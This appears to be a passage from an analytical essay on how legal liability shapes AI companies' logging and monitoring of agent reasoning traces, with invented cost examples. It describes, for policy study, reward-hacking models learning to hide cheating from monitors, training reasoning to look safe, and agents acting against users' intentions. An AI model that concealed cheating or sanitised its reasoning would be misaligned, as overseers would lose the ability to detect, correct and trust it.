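Raw text can mislead even careful readers. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the July message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. A lawyer who quoted those messages after the first visit could have given jurors the wrong idea of who was directing whom.

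Reruns are possible only if the developer still has the model, and developers retire models regularly. A claimant who expects to need reruns should therefore ask early for an order preserving the model and its settings as well as the log. Both sides will also have to disclose their testing. Cox warns that AI testing can become a "discovery trap", and an expert who reports that the agent bought the shares in 740 of 1,000 runs should expect a demand for all 1,000 transcripts, along with any earlier batch that gave a different result.

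This can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI gave them for free. The battery case would need only a small fraction of that, but the expert's fees alone might exceed what a renter with minor burns could recover. Her lawyers might do better to leave the agent's reasons out of the case and use the trace to show what the company could have read and blocked.

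## How liability would change what companies log and monitor

If renters start winning cases by showing what a company could have read in its AI's reasoning traces, some lawyers at other companies will suggest keeping fewer traces. Without a trace from the purchasing agent, there would be no note about unlisted suppliers, and the renter would have a weaker case even though the batteries were just as dangerous.

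### Why a lawyer might advise against a log

VandeHei and Allen write that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because the AI companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm. They expect general counsels to push for milder language. A company that dislikes its model's reasoning traces can respond more crudely, by not recording them, deleting them sooner or training the model to write something more presentable.

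In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan finds the same problem in developers' safety research. A test that reveals a danger gives claimants evidence of causation and of the developer's knowledge, which can lead to punitive damages. In one of his examples, a developer must choose between publishing a model for anyone to download and offering it only through its own servers. On its own servers, the developer can log how people use the model, so victims of a cyberattack might be able to prove that the attacker used it. Publishing the model is riskier but leaves no such log. He thinks strict liability would not solve this, because a company that pays regardless of care has even more to lose from proof that its model caused the harm.

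According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), unresolved questions about liability discourage companies from reporting incidents fully, and many developers keep data briefly or not at all. Fear of lawsuits may not be why they keep so little data, since privacy is also a good reason to limit retention.

### Training the text to look harmless

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at several leading developers, want companies to measure how well people can monitor their models' traces, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. But they make no recommendation on whether to show traces to users. They fear that legal and reputational risks would push developers to train the reasoning to "look safe". Courts could create the same pressure by regularly ordering companies to hand over traces.

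Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, explains with a simple model how such training can go wrong. Suppose an AI model cannot do a task honestly, and its developer withholds the reward of 1 whenever a monitor catches it cheating. Cheating costs the model *k*, and hiding it costs a further *c*. If the monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*open and hidden cheating with probability *d*hidden, the expected payoffs are:

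open cheating = 1 − *d*open − *k*

hidden cheating = 1 − *d*hidden − *c* − *k*

In an invented example, a monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. Undetected cheating earns a reward of 1, with 0.05 deducted for any attempt to cheat and another 0.05 for hiding it. The expected reward is then 0.05 for open cheating, 0.60 for hidden cheating and zero for giving up, so training favours hidden cheating. When the model switches from open to hidden cheating, the monitor's alerts fall by two-thirds, and the developer may think it has solved the problem. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating to make it less rewarding than giving up.

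A developer that, on legal advice, penalised incriminating sentences in its model's traces would be doing deliberately what Google did by accident in the training run described earlier. But penalties do not always backfire. Hochberg reanalysed published training runs that penalised models when software detected signs of deception in their internal activity. Large gaps between visible and hidden test results, a possible sign of gaming, appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty but only 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty. None of this shows that any developer has cleaned up its traces to avoid a lawsuit.

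### Evidence from data breaches, medicine and aviation

The best evidence that liability changes what companies write down comes from cybersecurity. After a breach, a company usually hires forensic investigators, whose findings may help the people suing it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before a 2020 ruling against Capital One made such reports harder to keep confidential, and in less than 25% afterwards.

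Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. One described a guideline of "no adjectives, no adverbs". Another kept recommendations out of reports, in case a client followed three of nine and then suffered a breach that one of the other six would have prevented. Investigators complained that companies forgot what they had learned, and that the incidents with written reports tended to be those that made the company look good.

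This evidence comes from interviews rather than counts of documents, but it makes the incentive argument hard to dismiss. It is less worrying for the traces themselves, because Schwarcz and colleagues found only limited evidence that the same fears distorted security work before a breach, and software writes traces routinely, before any accident. An engineer's analysis of a trace after an accident is much more like a breach report. This suggests that companies facing more liability may well keep their logs but avoid writing down what they learned from them.

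Medicine offers weaker evidence. Hochberg cites a 2000 review estimating that 50–96% of adverse events went unreported, but staff have reasons besides lawsuits for not reporting mistakes, including embarrassment and lack of time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a more hopeful case, in which American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled confidential claims data and used it to develop better practices. Anaesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. This suggests that an industry can learn from its lawsuits, but not that confidentiality made doctors keep better notes.

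American pilots can report safety problems to a system that NASA runs. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots use the system heavily, so people evidently report when doing so protects them. But the waiver excludes accidents and doesn't protect pilots from lawsuits by injured passengers. Cockpit recorders are also mandatory, so airlines' behaviour reveals little about whether an AI company would keep logging if it could stop.

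### Why a company might log anyway

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues the opposite, that liability gives companies a financial reason to identify risks, test for them and build protections before anyone gets hurt. Monitoring its AI agents should leave a company with fewer accidents to pay for, and failing to monitor them may itself be negligent, particularly if review costs less than the losses it would prevent.

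A log can also clear a company. Suppose the purchasing agent had written "Supplier on approved list, fire certificate attached", and the log contained a certificate that the supplier had forged. The rental company could show the jury that the agent had made a sensible check and that the forgery was convincing. Ramakrishnan accepts that companies can use their diligence as proof of reasonable care, though he thinks the record also helps claimants.

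Insurers may insist on logs too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that claims adjusters cannot trace an error to its source without them, and it suggests making payouts conditional on good practice. A company without a log might do better in court but lose its insurance payout.

Destroying a log after an accident is much riskier legally than never having kept one. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to cure that harm, such as letting jurors hear about the loss. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, or enter judgment against it. Destroying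 records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

The harshest measures in Rule 37(e) require intent, partly because the rule's drafters thought companies were spending too much on preserving everything for fear of being penalized for accidental losses. A company that adopts a seven-day deletion policy before any dispute arises faces little risk under the rule, provided it suspends the policy once a lawsuit is foreseeable. So although the rule deters companies from destroying logs, it gives them no reason to start keeping them.

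### Larkspur and Moss

Whether logging pays depends on how often the log hurts the company in court. Take two invented bicycle rental companies, Larkspur and Moss, which use the same purchasing agent. Larkspur spends $10,000 a year on storing traces and $140,000 on reviewing the suspicious ones. Moss does neither. Moss's purchases injure ten people a year, each of whom loses $200,000. Larkspur's reviewers prevent four of those injuries, leaving six. Injured people win 80% of their cases if they have a log to show the jury and 30% if they don't. The annual costs are:

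Larkspur: 6 × 0.80 × $200,000 + $150,000 = $1.11 million

Moss: 10 × 0.30 × $200,000 = $600,000

Larkspur has spent $150,000 to prevent $800,000 of harm, yet it is $510,000 worse off than Moss. It would do better than Moss only if claimants with a log won less than 37.5% of the time. A company might manage that if its log mostly shows careful checks, but it would not if the log is full of ignored warnings.

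Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, analysed a similar problem with wrongdoing by employees. They concluded that, except in special cases, strict liability alone cannot make companies both police their employees properly and take account of the full cost of their business. Arlen later said that this kind of liability "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate" (Corporate Crime Reporter, *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*).

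### Mandatory logging

The most direct remedy is to require companies by law to keep logs, as the EU already does for some high-risk systems. METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For the worst incidents, it wants outside researchers to get complete transcripts, interview staff and rerun the models. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

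For cyberattacks, Schwarcz and colleagues suggest an automatic system that would copy server logs and other evidence for claimants, separately from the company's own investigation. A similar system for AI agents would stop the company from choosing what to keep.

Mandatory logging helps injured people in court, but the logs may contain customers' private information, and the cost would be hardest on small companies. Requiring logs also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them or that the reasoning traces are informative. In the experiments described earlier, an instruction to stay on topic made traces much less likely to mention an irrelevant influence. A good logging law would therefore also cover the agent's instructions, the messages it received, its tool calls and any alerts, because those records are harder to make look innocent.

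### Protecting later safety fixes

Suppose the rental company blocks payments to unlisted suppliers the week after the fire. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the renter from using the block to prove that the company was negligent or the purchasing agent defective. Without the rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that jurors would treat it as an admission of fault. The renter can still use the block for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by the company that blocking payments was impossible.

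The rule already applies to cases about AI. It does fairly little harm to victims' cases, because an expert can usually explain that the precaution was available. It also doesn't protect a company that changes nothing, since it excludes only evidence of measures the company took.

Many courts, however, do not extend the rule to the investigation that led to the fix. A jury could therefore see an engineer's memo concluding that the agent saw the approved list and ignored it, even if the jury never learned of the payment block. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar evidence rule for the response to a cyberattack, along with a new privilege for incident reports and internal discussions. Lawmakers could adapt both for a company's review of its own AI agent, which would give companies less reason to tell engineers not to write anything down. But victims would lose access to the clearest account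 of what went wrong, so Schwarcz and colleagues would pair the privilege with new duties to disclose the underlying evidence.

### Protecting incident reports

American aviation law separates finding the cause of a crash from deciding who pays. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates, and no part of its accident report is admissible in a lawsuit for damages. Claimants can use the board's factual reports but need their own experts to argue the cause. Cockpit voice recordings, the closest equivalent to a reasoning trace, have extra protection. A claimant can obtain one in discovery only if a judge finds that the public transcript is not enough for a fair trial.

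Several authors have proposed parts of this arrangement for AI. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends that Indian regulators combine mandatory reports of high-risk incidents with liability protection for reports made in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours that can give a company a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Serious or bad-faith cases would not qualify. Hochberg proposes that developers report incidents and near misses to an independent body, including what they changed and whether an independent monitor confirmed that the change worked.

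The cost to victims depends on what the protection covers. Reducing a fine takes nothing from the renter, but immunity from civil claims would leave her without compensation for her burns. Arlen and Kraakman would reduce penalties for companies that monitor and report wrongdoing, but would still charge them the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a $200,000 injury with an 80% chance of detection, the charge would be $250,000. They criticise the privileges that many American states gave to companies' environmental audits for not giving companies adequate reasons to monitor, investigate and report.

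The aviation model also depends on an investigator with legal powers, whereas Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's permission. If companies received the protection without such an investigator, they could report incidents vaguely and withhold the useful details.

### A presumption against a company with no log

Courts could instead presume against a company that has no log. American medical law has a precedent in *Public Health Trust of Dade County v. Valcin* (1987), where a hospital could not produce the record of a sterilisation operation on a woman who later had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. The Florida Supreme Court held that if a missing record prevents a patient from proving her case, a court can presume negligence and require the hospital to disprove it. The hospital had a duty to make the record, however, and the rental company had no comparable duty to keep traces.

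An expert group advising the European Commission proposed both the duty and the presumption in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). Producers would have to build in logging where it was proportionate, considering its cost, the risks and other people's rights. If the log was missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to it, the court would presume whatever the log should have helped to prove. The defendant could rebut the presumption. An operator that had to pay because the producer had not provided logging could recover the money from the producer. This right of recovery would help a rental company whose developer gave it only summaries.

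Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures instead consider damages beyond compensation when a developer loses a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. He would also let a claimant reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. A missing log would then matter less, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully remove developers' incentive not to look for problems. He thinks governments must also require developers to investigate risks and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

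A presumption helps victims but can be unfair to defendants. A company that switched off logging to protect its customers' privacy could lose a case even though it had done nothing else wrong.

### The two companies under each rule

The table applies these rules to Larkspur and Moss, on the assumption that a presumption would raise the success rate of claimants without a log from 30% to 90% and that extra damages would double what Moss pays when it loses.

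| Rule | Larkspur's annual cost | Moss's annual cost | Claimants who win, Larkspur / Moss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $1.11 million | $0.60 million | 80% / 30% |
| Mandatory logging, if Moss leaves its log unread | $1.11 million | $1.61 million | 80% / 80% |
| Rule 407 | $1.11 million | $0.60 million | 80% / 30% |
| Protection for incident reports only | $1.11 million | $0.60 million | 80% / 30% |
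| Protection for the log as well | $0.51 million | $0.60 million | 30% / 30% |
| Presumption against a missing log | $1.11 million | $1.80 million | 80% / 90% |
| Double damages for failing to investigate | $1.11 million | $1.20 million | 80% / 30% |

Rule 407 and protection for incident reports affect whether Larkspur investigates properly and fixes the problem after an accident. They do not affect whether it keeps a log, because claimants can still obtain the log. Protecting the log as well makes logging slightly cheaper than not logging, but only because most of the people Larkspur injures then recover nothing.

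Under mandatory logging, Moss could cut its costs from $1.61 million to $1.11 million by reading the log. The damaging evidence would exist anyway, so Moss might as well use it to prevent injuries. The saving would shrink if reading the log exposed Moss to punitive damages for warnings it then ignored. A much weaker presumption than the one in the table could still give Moss a financial reason to log, because logging costs less than not logging once claimants without a log win more than about 56% of the time.

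All these results assume that the log contains something useful. If Moss complied with a logging law but told its agent to write only about prices and delivery dates, claimants might still win only 30% of the time. Moss would then pay $610,000 a year, almost as little as with no log. The same instruction could also defeat a presumption that applied only when the log was missing.
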